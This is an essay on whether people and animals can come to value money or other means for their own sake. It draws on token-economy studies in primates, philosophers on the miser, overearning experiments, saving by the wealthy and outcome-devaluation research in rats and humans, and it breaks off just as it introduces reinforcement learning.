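In an online discussion of utility functions, one participant wrote that he did not value money terminally at all but pretended that he did. Each time he stood to gain or lose some money, working out the expected utility of everything he might buy would have taken too much effort. Economists use the indirect utility function for a similar reason. Autor says it is worth calculating because "it saves us time." Once an economist has the function, she can put in prices and income to find the most utility a consumer can get, without solving the choice problem again.

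Someone who takes this shortcut gives money a stored value, which is the worth an agent has learned to attach to a means and uses without working out again what the means now leads to. Suppose the woman who went off concerts keeps using her old figure of 0.04. Someone offers her one unit of pay for a task whose dullness she values at -0.02. She accepts because 0.04 is more than 0.02, but the money is now worth only 0.01 to her, so she ends up 0.01 worse off. Another participant in the discussion accepted that an approximation need not be a mistake, but said it was a mistake to confuse it with the thing it approximates.

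People may give money a value of its own only to save calculation, which is a plausible account of most saving and haggling. If so, they should correct that value when they have time and a reason to think about it. The woman who notices that she no longer goes to concerts, for example, should start turning down dull tasks. But this account doesn't cover someone who agrees that more money would get him nothing else he wants and still wants more, because he has already thought it through. Some people, such as misers, do seem to want money for itself in this way.

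### Chimpanzees and poker chips

Psychologists have studied how animals treat objects that are useful only in exchange. In the 1930s John Wolfe, at the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology, trained six young chimpanzees to put white poker chips into a slot machine that delivered a grape for each one. Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account of the work, says he then threw chips on the floor together with brass slugs, which fitted the slot but produced no grapes. At first the chimpanzees grabbed both, but within a few days they were scrambling for the chips, stealing them from each other and leaving the slugs.

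Wolfe then had the chimpanzees earn chips by lifting a weighted handle. According to the magazine, they worked as readily for chips as for grapes and did nothing for slugs. *Evolutionary origins of money categorization and exchange* (De Petrillo, Caroli and colleagues, 2019) describes a less tidy result, in which three chimpanzees performed about equally well for food and tokens but a fourth did better for food. In experiments Cowles published in 1937, two chimpanzees quickly learned to tell stimuli apart whether he rewarded them with food or tokens, though one did better overall with food.

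Two of Wolfe's chimpanzees, Moos and Bimba, would work for chips they could not spend until the next day, while another, Velt, stopped working when he had to wait an hour. The number of chips they already had also affected how hard they worked. Moos once lifted an 18-pound handle 185 times in ten minutes when he started with no chips, but only 13 times when Wolfe gave him 30 chips first. This resembles the falling value of extra wealth in the economists' formula, but it doesn't show why Moos wanted the chips, because an animal might also tire of collecting something it liked for itself.

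Wolfe's coloured chips are better evidence. A blue chip bought two grapes, a red chip bought a drink of water, and a yellow chip bought a ride home on the experimenter's back. Thirsty chimpanzees passed over the white and blue chips and took the red. A chimpanzee called Bula was buying grapes with blue chips when the experimenter put a white rat on the floor beside her. She edged round the rat, seized a yellow chip, put it in the slot by the door and jumped on to his back. The yellow chip still bought the same ride, but she now wanted to leave.

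The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that some writers read too much into the chimpanzees' use of chips. In a passage on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* page, he recalls training a rat to do something similar, to show that operant conditioning could explain it. Operant conditioning is learning in which a reward makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. Spending a token is therefore weak evidence that an animal is thinking about what the token buys, although Skinner's rat doesn't prove that the chimpanzees had no idea what the chips were for. Bula's switch to the yellow chip is stronger evidence of such thinking, but it comes from a magazine's story about one animal.

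The brass slugs had never bought anything, so the chimpanzees' indifference to them doesn't show what happens when a token stops buying food. De Petrillo and colleagues tested this with six capuchin monkeys, using tokens the monkeys had exchanged for food in earlier studies. Over several sessions, an experimenter held out her hand for tokens and gave nothing in return, until the monkey stopped handing them over. When the monkeys later chose from a mixture of objects, they exchanged far more tokens that still bought food than ones that no longer did. They also exchanged newly introduced tokens about as often as familiar ones, as long as both bought food.

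So the capuchins passed a version of the dependence test, but they needed repeated failures to do it. A person who hears that a banknote is no longer legal tender can stop trying to spend it at once. The monkeys' behaviour fits a stored value that fades with experience at least as well as an understanding that the token had become useless. In a second experiment, they gave up food for a token, then exchanged the token for other food. They did this more successfully when they stood to gain more, so a token could be worth more to them than food they could eat straight away.

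Some animals keep exchanging things when they apparently gain nothing from it. Trader, a monkey from the San Diego zoo, learned to exchange coloured chips for different foods. According to *Natural History*, he sometimes handed over green chips, which got him bread he would not eat, and yellow chips, which got him nothing. He usually did this just after eating a lot of his favourite food. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* describes birds that pushed other objects through the wire mesh when they had no tokens. Researchers who saw ravens and capuchins do similar things suggested that the animals liked exchanging for its own sake. The birds may instead have learned that food tends to follow when they hand over an object. If the animals did enjoy exchanging, they gave terminal value to the trade and not to the token.

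Later researchers usually class tokens as conditioned reinforcers, which work as rewards because of their relation to other rewards. De Petrillo and colleagues take this description from a 2009 review by Hackenberg, which also covers similar findings in rats and pigeons. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) write that chimpanzees relate the value of food to a token and respond similarly to both. Other researchers doubt that animals treat the two as fully equivalent, partly because capuchins judged quantities less well when choosing between tokens than between foods. *Token Reinforcement*, a 2023 article from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, notes that therapists use tokens widely but that the processes behind them remain largely unexplored.

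Tokens that buy several kinds of reward should hold their value better when one of those rewards loses its appeal, and there is some evidence that they do. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* summarises a 2018 experiment that measured how much work children with autism and developmental delays would do for a reward before giving up. Two of the children were given snacks beforehand. They then gave up sooner when working for snacks, but not when working for tokens, and chose to work for leisure items over snacks. Two children are a very small sample, but the result is what one would expect if the tokens could still buy something they wanted.

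### Security and status

Wealth also seems to benefit its owner while it sits in the bank. It makes her feel safe, and other people may admire her for having it. The indirect utility function leaves out these benefits because it includes only the utility she gets from goods she buys. Does it follow that she values wealth for itself?

Part of the security that money provides is the ability to make purchases that may never be needed. Suppose a woman's roof has a one in ten chance of leaking this winter, and a leak she couldn't afford to repair would lower her utility by 5. Having the money for the repair is worth 0.5 to her for this reason alone, even if the roof never leaks. She may also sleep better knowing she could pay, which could be worth another 0.2. This peace of mind is a separate outcome because it comes from holding the money, not from spending it. The total is 0.7. Listing the 0.5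 once as a possible repair and again as "security" would count it twice.

The protection and the peace of mind are both effects of having the money, so she can value both while valuing the money only as a means. She can also lose one without the other. If her bank failed overnight and nobody told her, she would lose the protection but keep the peace of mind until she found out.

Status is harder to treat as a purchase, because a rich man can enjoy it without spending anything. Hutcheson counted the desire for honour among the original desires. He observed that people will pursue a jewel, a title or a style of dress merely because it has become a mark of honour, and that they choose some things because they are rare or expensive. On this view status is a separate end, and wealth is one of the means to it. Wealth could then keep some value in a town where every shop was empty, provided it still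 brought its owner status.

We can test whether a man wants wealth for status by supposing that nobody will ever learn of his fortune. If he then loses interest in making it larger, he wanted admiration. But he might only want to be the richest man in town, whether or not anyone knows. Being the richest means having more money than everyone else there, whereas admiration is an effect of having it. So he does not value his money as a means to being the richest, and he might go on wanting more of it with nothing to buy and nobody to impress.

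## The miser: how a means comes to be wanted for itself

A man who wants ever more money, with nothing to buy and nobody to impress, resembles the miser of fables. In one of Aesop's, a miser sells everything he owns to buy a lump of gold, buries it and goes every day to look at the spot. A thief digs up the gold and takes it. A neighbour finds the miser in tears and advises him to bury a stone there and imagine it is the gold, since it will do him just as much good.

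The neighbour assumes that gold has only instrumental value, so gold that its owner will never spend is worth no more than a stone. Samuel Johnson likewise wrote, in a passage reproduced on the Johnson Essays site, that riches have no value in themselves, and that people who want them for any reason except what they procure "confound the means with the end". Alexander Pope, in the outline at the head of *Epistle III. To Allen Lord Bathurst*, called avarice "an absolute frenzy, without an end or purpose", but he also undertook to show how a miser acts on principles that seem reasonable to him. If the miser has come to want the gold itself, he is not confused, and a stone is no substitute.

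### From means to end

In 1731 John Gay, an English clergyman (not the author of *The Beggar's Opera*), explained how a means comes to be wanted for itself. He was arguing against Hutcheson, who held that people approve of virtue through a natural moral sense. Gay thought they acquired the love of virtue, and he used the love of money to show how, since nobody supposes that misers are born with it. A man first notices that money brings him many advantages, so he comes to take pleasure in having it and wants to get it and keep it. Eventually he drops the intermediate steps and associates money directly with happiness. Gay added that the association can last after the man has forgotten what first connected the two, and even after that connection has ceased to exist.

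Like Gay's miser, the man who wanted chocolate skipped steps when he gave his car keys a value of their own, but he could set that value to zero when he heard the news. The miser has attached pleasure to his money, and he may go on feeling that pleasure whatever he learns about the shops.

The physician David Hartley credited Gay with the idea and built a general psychology on it in *Observations on Man* (1749). He thought that sensations that occur together leave traces that later revive each other. A child who keeps seeing coins exchanged for sweets and toys will come to feel a little of those pleasures at the sight of a coin, without reasoning about its advantages. Traces of hundreds of pleasures then merge into one feeling whose parts the child cannot pick out, just as nobody can taste the separate ingredients of a compound medicine. Money has accompanied more kinds of pleasure than almost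 anything else, which would explain why more people hoard money than bus tickets. The theory also implies that the love of money should slowly fade in someone who keeps getting coins without any accompanying pleasures.

John Stuart Mill relied on the same mechanism in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), but he was more interested in its result. He was defending the claim that people desire nothing except happiness, and virtue looked like a counterexample because some people desire it for itself. Mill replied by comparing virtue to money. Money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", yet people often want to possess it more than they want to use it, and this desire can grow while their desires for the things it buys decline. He concluded that they then desire money "not for the sake of an end, but as part of the end", which is their happiness.

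G. E. Moore thought this was nonsense. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, so Moore asked whether the coins themselves were supposed to be in the miser's mind, as part of his pleasant feelings. Mill could answer that the new component is the enjoyment of having money. But then the money is a means to the enjoyment, and the miser should take his neighbour's advice if he can believe the stone is gold. If a miser would rather check the hole than take a pill that made him sure of his gold, he wants the gold and not just the enjoyment. He is like the mother who refuses her pill and jumps in front of the truck.

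Georg Simmel, a German sociologist and philosopher, put less weight on pleasure and more on the limits of attention. In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), he argued that people cannot do the step in front of them well while keeping the final purpose in mind, so they give the step their full attention. This is usually sensible, but the longer the chain of means, the more easily they forget the purpose. Money is especially likely to take its place, because it has no particular purpose and serves nearly all of them. Simmel also thought that money suits the miser because it has no qualities beyond its amount, and so cannot disappoint him as a house or a painting might. The miser enjoys the power to buy, which he would lose by spending his money.

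If Simmel was right about the miser's enjoyment, a currency reform that made the miser's banknotes worthless would destroy that enjoyment, even though he never meant to spend them. A miser who loved the notes themselves could still enjoy counting them.

Gordon Allport, an American psychologist, argued in 1937 that an adult's motives no longer depend on the earlier motives they grew out of. He called this functional autonomy. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may long for it after he has retired rich, and a miser who learned thrift in poverty may become stingier after he no longer needs to save. The concept describes this change better than it explains how it happens. Allport later distinguished two kinds of autonomy. Routines and addictions persist through repetition, while other motives last because they have become part of how a person sees himself. Only the second kind looks like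 terminal value.

These accounts suggest different cures. If the miser has only lost sight of his purpose, as Simmel thought, reminding him of it might be enough. On Hartley's account, a reminder should do little, though years of getting no pleasure from his coins might help. Allport would not have expected much from either. Psychologists have mostly studied cases that a reminder can cure.

### Points for ice cream

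*Medium Maximization* (Hsee, 2003) defines a medium as a token, such as points or money, that people get immediately for their effort. It has no value in itself, but they can trade it for something they want.

AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* summarises an experiment in which students could work for six minutes to get a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes to get a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose the shorter task. A separate group faced the same tasks, but six minutes earned 60 points and seven minutes earned 100. Anything from 50 to 99 points bought vanilla, and 100 points bought pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task.

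The points made the longer task look like the better deal. It earned about 14 points a minute, compared with 10 for the shorter one, but the extra 40 points only got students a flavour that most of them seem to have liked less. Hsee calls this an illusion of advantage and describes two other illusions. A medium can make an uncertain outcome seem certain, as when someone is sure to receive points but can spend them only on a raffle ticket. It can also hide diminishing returns. If every hour of work earns 100 points, the fifth hour looks as good as the first, even if the first hour's points buy dinner and the fifth hour's points buy a fifth dinner.

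The students may have taken the higher price as a sign that pistachio was the better ice cream, which would make their choice less foolish. Either way, they exchanged their points for ice cream. The medium affected which outcome they chose, but nothing suggests that they wanted the points without the ice cream. Spiller and Ariely (2020) connect this effect with the better-known tendency to respond to the figure on a pay slip even when wages and prices have moved together and the pay buys no more than before. That is also a mistake about how much a means will get someone.

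People do not overrate every means. Chicago Booth Review's *Want to Motivate People?* (2018) describes research by Ayelet Fishbach and Franklin Shaddy, which found that people would rather invest in a goal than in the means to it, even when this led them to overinvest. The two results may be compatible, because people collect points but have to pay a delivery charge.

### More chocolate than anyone can eat

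People who keep earning after they have enough may be saving for retirement, emergencies or their children. In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee and three colleagues tried to remove all such reasons. Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with a noise like sawing wood. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises, and low earners got one for every 120. Afterwards they could eat what they had earned, but the researchers had told them in advance that they could not take any away.

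High earners earned an average of 10.7 chocolates and ate 4.3, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013). Low earners earned 2.5. These averages imply about 210 noises for the high earners and 300 for the low earners, a small difference given that the high earners' rate of pay was six times the low earners'. The researchers concluded that people work until they are tired, not until they have enough, which they called "mindless accumulation". Big Think adds that even the low earners left some chocolate uneaten, and that one participant earned 50 and ate 28. It also reports that participants had not simply misjudged their appetites, because a separate group's estimates of how much chocolate they would work for did not fit that explanation.

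The participants had not wanted the work of pressing the button for its own sake. In another version of the experiment, the researchers stopped some people from earning more than 12 chocolates. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that these people listened to fewer noises and more music, and rated themselves happier than those who could go on earning.

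A further experiment used jokes instead of chocolates, because the researchers could not make anyone eat. All the jokes a participant earned appeared on the screen within three minutes, so someone who earned too many had no time to read them. The best number to earn was about 6.6. Participants earned 11.3 on average, but those whom the researchers first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier. Simmel's account would suggest this sort of cure. A miser in Mill's sense would have answered that he wanted as many as possible, but these participants already had the end of enjoying some jokes, and the question was enough to remind them of it.

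Later work suggests that some overearning is harder to correct. *When enough is not enough* reports that people with greedier dispositions overearned more in a lab study of 153 people. A survey of 297 people suggested that greedier people do this because they find the pursuit of wealth more important, not because they mind the work less. In another lab study, 133 of 185 participants returned for a second session. They overearned less the second time, as one would expect if they were learning from a mistake, but they did not stop, and the greedier ones still overearned more. A strong belief in the importance of wealth could be a terminal value or an exaggerated idea of what wealth brings.

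*Mind over money* (2026) reports that exposing people to cues about money made them overearn more. An eight-minute guided meditation made people less responsive to the cues and reduced their overearning. If such a short exercise can weaken the tendency, at least some of it depends on what people are attending to. But *The perplexing roles of mindfulness on greed and mindful consumption* (2026) found that a mindfulness exercise had no direct effect on greed. Perhaps meditation reduces overearning without changing how much people want to be rich.

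### What people expect money to do for them

Hsee has said that his team does not claim the laboratory results apply directly to ordinary work. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião came closer to real decisions in *Is Money Overrated?* (2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They asked 2,775 Americans how much a 20 per cent rise in income would add to life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 6.8 points for themselves and 5.2 for the average person. The research they cite, including a long-term study of lottery winners, puts the effect at about 1 point.

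People may remember how good a pay rise felt and forget how soon they got used to it. Suppose a rise adds 3 points to someone's happiness at first, but only 1 point once he gets used to the new income. If he learns only from the first few weeks, he will expect 3 points from every rise, however many he gets.

Half the participants, chosen at random, then read a summary of the evidence. Afterwards, their average estimate for themselves was 4.23, compared with 6.95 for the other half, and about a third of the change remained a month later. They also became less willing to take a job that paid 20 per cent more for 20 per cent longer hours. This effect was small (0.089 standard deviations) and less certain for some of the other choices, such as those involving longer commutes or less sleep.

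So some of the desire for money depends on a false belief about what money leads to, and people want money less when they correct that belief. The effect was small, but this does not show that the rest of the desire is for money itself, because the participants still expected four times as much satisfaction as the evidence suggested, and people hope to get other things from money besides satisfaction with life.

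### When the means and the end fuse

*A structural model of intrinsic motivation* (Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, 2018) proposes a more general account of how activities become ends in themselves. On this account, an activity becomes an end to the degree that a person stops perceiving it as separate from its goal. Four things encourage this: the activity and the goal have often occurred together, each is linked to little else, they resemble each other, and the goal follows the activity immediately.

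Fishbach and Woolley give the example of a gambler in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*. People usually regard wealth as a reward outside the work that earns it, but for the gambler the prospect of wealth is part of the thrill of pulling the lever. Psychologists often measure intrinsic motivation with a form of the dependence test, in which they announce that the session is over, or stop the reward, and see whether people carry on. In a well-known 1973 experiment, children who had drawn pictures for a promised award later drew much less when no award was offered. Fishbach and Woolley think the award weakened the link between drawing and self-expression. Likewise, children aged three to five ate less of a food when researchers told them it would help them read or count.

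This makes money an odd candidate for fusion. People have often paired it with rewards, but it serves many goals, and the rewards may come years later. On Hartley's account, the variety of pleasures that money brings should make people love it more, whereas on the fusion account that variety should weaken money's link with each pleasure. Fusion seems better at explaining someone who loves *making* money, such as a trader who finds each deal exciting, than a miser, who loves having it. The miser would be delighted by an inheritance that might bore the trader.

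*The impact of enterprise digital transformation on employees' intrinsic motivation* restates the theory with the condition that an activity takes on a goal's value only if the goal is active. If this is right, a trader who stopped caring about wealth should eventually find the deals dull. Allport's sailor, by contrast, still longs for the sea after he no longer needs the wages.

### Why the rich save so much

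The economists Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes estimated in 2004 that American households in the bottom fifth by income saved less than 5 per cent of their income, while those in the top twentieth saved more than 40 per cent. In the simplest economic model, people save while they work and spend their savings in retirement, so the rich would not save a much larger share than anybody else or die with vast fortunes.

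Christopher Carroll took up the problem in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (1998). He argued that the simple model fails, and that adding a concern for one's descendants' standard of living does not rescue it. He proposed putting wealth into the utility function alongside consumption. Suppose a retired woman spends c and keeps k, and her utility is

u = −1/c + ln(k + 100)

If she spends c and keeps k, one more unit of spending adds about 1/c², and one more unit kept adds about 1/(k + 100). If she has 10, she spends it all, because the two are then equal at 1/100. If she has 32, she spends 11 and keeps 21. If she has 320, she spends 20 and keeps 300. Between the first case and the last, her wealth grows 32-fold but her spending only doubles. This is roughly the pattern Carroll wanted to explain, in which people of modest means save little and the very rich save most of what they have.

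The second term could represent the miser's love of money, but the formula doesn't specify why she wants the wealth. Carroll suggested that the rich may regard accumulating wealth as an end in itself, or that unspent wealth may bring them things such as power and status. They would save in the same way in both cases. The formula can also describe a woman who cares about bequests, if k is what she leaves to her children, and the economist Mariacristina De Nardi has used a very similar term for that purpose.

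The wish to leave a bequest explains some of the saving. However, Michael Hurd found in 1987 that retired Americans with children spent down their wealth no more slowly than those without. Some of the childless may have been saving for nephews or charities, but Hurd's result makes it hard to attribute most saving in old age to parental love. Fear of large bills is another reason to save. De Nardi, Eric French and John Jones showed in 2010 that medical costs which rise steeply with age can explain why many old people spend so cautiously. This explanation fits a retired dentist better than a billionaire, who could pay any hospital bill.

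For other people, the explanation is self-respect. Park, Ward and Naragon-Gainey (2017), in *It's All About the Money (For Some)*, measured how far people base their self-worth on financial success. The more people did this, the more often they compared their finances with other people's, and the more stress and anxiety and less autonomy they reported. If they want money in order to feel worthy, they want it as a means, though apparently not a very effective one.

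Wojciech Kopczuk came closest to applying the dependence test, in a 2007 study of American estate tax returns. Wealthy people who died after an illness of months or years left estates 15 to 20 per cent smaller than those who died suddenly. After an illness of days or weeks, estates were 5 to 10 per cent smaller. The dying had apparently made arrangements to reduce the tax. Kopczuk inferred that they cared what happened to their estates but cared more about keeping their wealth while they lived. This behaviour fits a terminal value for owning money, since nobody can own it after death. It fits a wish for security and control just as well, because a person with a few months left has much less to guard against.

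### What the miser wants

Real savers nearly always have some outcome beyond the money itself that they could be aiming at. But suppose a miser has no heirs, fears no illness, hides his fortune from everyone and knows that he will never spend it. It is more accurate to say that money has become a terminal value for him than that he values a means without valuing its end, because he expects nothing further from his gold. The gold could still buy a house, but that is not why he wants it. People call it a means because it is one for them, as it once was for him.

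The miser still values some things instrumentally. He buys a padlock to protect the hoard and walks home to save the bus fare. If he learned that the gold was fake, he would have no use for the padlock and no reason to walk. His goals are structured like anyone else's, except that his final end is unusual. He is a counterexample to Aristotle's view of wealth only if Aristotle meant that nobody *could* treat wealth as a final end, rather than that nobody should. The regress argument still holds in his case, because his chain of goals ends with the gold, which he wants for itself.

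Johnson's word "confound" fits a different man, who wants money for what it can do but is wrong about how much it can do. He should change his behaviour when he learns the facts, or when someone prompts him to think about them, as the people earning jokes did. The true miser's desire for money doesn't depend on beliefs about what it can buy or how satisfying that would be, so learning those facts gives him no reason to change.

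A man who saves from habit may also be unmoved by the facts, but we can tell him from the miser by what he does when a better way of getting money comes along. Suppose both men drop their coins into a jar every evening, and a perfectly safe bank opens next door and offers interest. The miser will take his coins to the bank. Money is working as a goal for him, because wanting it leads him to give up old means for new ones. The man with the habit may know about the interest and keep using the jar, because he is attached to the routine rather than the total.

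Saving out of fear is harder to distinguish from valuing money for itself. Someone who went hungry as a child may save all his life because a full account calms him, long after any danger has passed. He will move his coins to the bank, and being told that he is rich may not ease his fear. But he values the money as a means to feeling calm. If treatment cured the fear and he began to spend, that would be good evidence that he had never wanted the money for itself. If he went on saving as contentedly as before, Allport's description would fit him, because poverty taught him to want money and he would still want it without the fear.

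## A rat and a program that pursue a means past its use

The man who keeps dropping coins into a jar when there is a safe bank next door can tell us whether he cares about the interest, but a rat can't tell us why it presses a lever for food. Psychologists therefore spoil the food and watch what the rat does. This procedure, called outcome devaluation, amounts to the dependence test run in a laboratory.

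Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported the first experiments of this sort. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type whether they pressed or not. They then made some of the rats averse to the food they had worked for, by making them ill after they ate it, and made a control group averse to the free food in the same way. When they returned the rats to the lever, which no longer produced anything, the rats averse to the lever's food pressed less than the controls.

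Both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion to one food, so nausea or a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. No food came out during the test. If pellets had arrived, a rat that didn't know what the lever was for could have learned to stop pressing because each press brought a nasty pellet. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought the pellets and that the pellets were now nasty.

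The rats pressed less, but they didn't stop, and Adams and Dickinson suspected that the remaining pressing was habit. Adams then varied the amount of training. In work he published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less when he spoiled the food, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food he had left alone. The rats with more training were pressing for pellets they would refuse to eat. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it changes as soon as its outcome loses its value, and a habit if it doesn't.

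Dickinson argued in 1985 that pressing becomes a habit when a rat stops experiencing a link between how much it presses and how much food it gets, and that the amount of training doesn't itself matter. A new rat presses at an uneven rate, so it finds that pressing more brings more food. With practice, it comes to press steadily and no longer finds out what happens when it presses less. As support, he pointed out that even brief training can produce habits if pressing more brings hardly any more food.

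Later experiments also suggest that practice alone doesn't determine whether an animal keeps working for an outcome that has lost its value. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes animals that had worked for alcohol for at least 100 sessions, on a schedule that delivered it after every third press on average. They still pressed less if they had just had some alcohol, though individual rats varied. By contrast, *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that its 13 rats adjusted to devaluation after one session but had stopped doing so by the sixth. Each trial in that experiment began with the lever sliding into the cage, and the sight of it may have been enough to trigger a press.

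### Tasting the difference

A man who was sick after a prawn curry may order another and discover at the first mouthful that he can't stand it. Anthony Dickinson and his colleague Bernard Balleine thought that a rat that had been ill after eating a food might similarly keep working for it until it tasted the food again, because only then would it find out that it disliked it. They called this incentive learning.

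Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how the two men tested the idea in the early 1990s. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then received an injection that made them ill. At the next opportunity, only the rats that had drunk the sugar again in the meantime pressed less. If the illness had simply taught the rats that sugar means sickness, the others should have pressed less too. Similarly, a change in a rat's hunger did not directly affect its lever pressing until it had eaten the food in its new state.

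The psychologist Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats worked less for a food that had made them ill, even if they had not tasted it again after becoming ill. Balleine and colleagues thought the equipment might explain the disagreement. In their earlier experiments, rats pressed a lever and then pushed open a panel to reach the food, and they pushed the panel less even without tasting the food again. Rescorla's equipment had no panel, so pressing the lever was the last step before reaching the food.

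To check this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, for sugar solution. Eight rats had the injection straight after the sugar session. The other eight had it six hours later, which was too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar on offer, the rats that had gone off it performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats had gone off the sugar, and half tasted it again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less than the rest, but the taste made no difference to the second.

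A planner that reasoned purely from cause and effect would have lost interest in both actions at once. The rats lost interest in the action nearest the food but kept performing the earlier one. Balleine and colleagues suggest that signals of food directly affect the action nearest to it, while the earlier action depends on what the animal has experienced the food to be worth.

A rat may press for sugar that it would now find disgusting. If it hasn't tasted the sugar since it was ill, it is better described as having outdated information about the end than as pursuing a means without caring about the end. It is like the woman who gets up at five because nobody has told her that the train is cancelled.

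### Working it out and looking it up

The usual explanation for the difference between the goal-directed rat and the habitual one is that animals have two ways of choosing. An animal can work out what an action leads to and what that is worth to it now, or it can use a stored (or "cached") value for the action, like the woman who kept using her old figure for money after she stopped liking concerts.

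*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* presents a computer model of the devaluation experiment in which the food is worth 1 during training and −1 after the poisoning. With those figures, a simple rule shows how a stored value forms. Suppose the lever's value V starts at 0, and each press moves it a fifth of the way towards whatever the press has just brought:

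new V = old V + 0.2 × (reward − old V)

The first pellet raises V to 0.20, the second to 0.36 and the third to 0.49. V reaches 0.89 after ten pellets and 0.99 after twenty. It hardly changes after that, because the rule now predicts each pellet's value almost exactly.

The experimenter then makes the rat ill after it eats pellets in its home cage, so a pellet is now worth −1. A rat that works things out would in effect reason that pressing, which brings a pellet, is also worth −1. But the stored value of pressing, V, is still 0.99, because the rule changes V only after a press and the rat has not pressed the lever since it fell ill.

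When lever pressing resumes and no food comes out, each press counts as a reward of 0. V falls to 0.79, then 0.63, and is still 0.11 after ten presses. If the lever delivered the spoiled pellets, V would fall faster, to 0.59, 0.27 and 0.02, and would drop below zero on the fourth press. So the stored value persists after the food loses its worth, but only until pressing supplies new evidence. The capuchin monkeys that needed several sessions to stop handing over worthless tokens fit the same pattern.

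After long practice in a stable environment, the stored value is nearly always right, so the animal gains little by calculating the value each time. This would explain why habits tend to form with training.

The finding about tasting suggests that a rat that works out what pressing will bring also relies on a stored value, but one attached to the food rather than the lever. Until it tastes the sugar again, the rat correctly expects pressing to bring sugar but values the sugar as it did before. One taste corrects that value, and the rat can then lose interest in the lever without pressing it again. A habitual rat's stored value is attached to the lever, so tasting the sugar can't change it.

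### Looking for the same thing in people

People have habits, but psychologists have had great trouble producing them in a laboratory. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have managed it in 2009. They taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks when certain patterns appeared on a screen. Sixteen trained for one day and fifteen for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it and went back to the task, which no longer delivered snacks. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were sick of, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

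de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts to get such an effect, the last two of them close copies of Tricomi's experiment.

| People | What they did | Amounts of training compared | How the outcome lost its worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Pressed a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | An experimenter disconnected one wrist's electrodes |
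| 72 | Pressed a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | An experimenter removed one earpiece |
| 43 | Pressed a key to win coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | A pretend market crash made some coins cost points |
| 64 | Pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | They ate one snack until they had had enough |
| 51 | Pressed keys for M&Ms or popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | They ate one snack until they had had enough |

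People adjusted to the change in all five experiments. In the first, they cut their responses by 74 per cent on the disconnected side and by 2 per cent on the other. Longer training did not reliably make them adjust less. The noise experiment came closest to showing such an effect. People with 48 trials differed somewhat from those with 4, but people with 96 trials did not, which does not fit well with habits that grow with practice.

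These failures don't show that people lack habits. De Wit and colleagues saw some pressing for the unwanted outcome in every experiment and thought the training might have been too short, citing a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a habit. They also describe an experiment in which people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. Tricomi's volunteers may have been under more strain than de Wit's, since they did the task inside a brain scanner. De Wit's volunteers also heard every day that they needn't press for food they didn't want, whereas Tricomi's three-day group heard it only on the first day.

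Two other teams later failed to repeat Tricomi's result and suggested that even brief training makes people about as habitual as the task can make them, so longer training adds nothing. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues instead that much of the apparent habit comes from devaluation that didn't work properly, because experimenters cannot make anyone eat and some volunteers may not understand what the task is for. The study therefore used money in place of snacks, and it also found no effect of longer training. If so, some of the people who seemed to pursue a means past its use still had a reason to pursue it.

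Researchers can also run the dependence test by keeping the reward just as attractive but changing the rules so that responding prevents it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* and had no more success.

At least one study did find that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports this result from a game that people played on their phones in daily life. However, the most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had more training and more rewards. The study also casts doubt on the idea that human habits consist of stored values. In an exploratory analysis, people who relied more on stored values in a separate measure were more likely to adjust when the outcome lost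 its worth. De Wit and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found no connection either way.

Ignorance can also look like habit. In the brain-imaging study *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, volunteers swiped left or right to earn gold or silver coins. Those who could say afterwards which swipe earned which coin were more likely to have adjusted when one coin lost its value. Someone who doesn't know which swipe earns the worthless coin will keep making it, even if they no longer value the coin.

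As of 2026, there is good evidence that long practice makes a rat's action independent of its outcome under some conditions, but the evidence from laboratory studies of people is weak.

### Keys and chests

In reinforcement learning, a programmer trains a program by giving it numerical rewards for some of its actions. In their standard introductory textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto distinguish the reward a program gets in a state from the state's value, which is the total reward the program can expect from then on. They regard rewards as primary and values as predictions of them, so without rewards there would be no values to estimate. This reasoning has the same structure as the regress argument.

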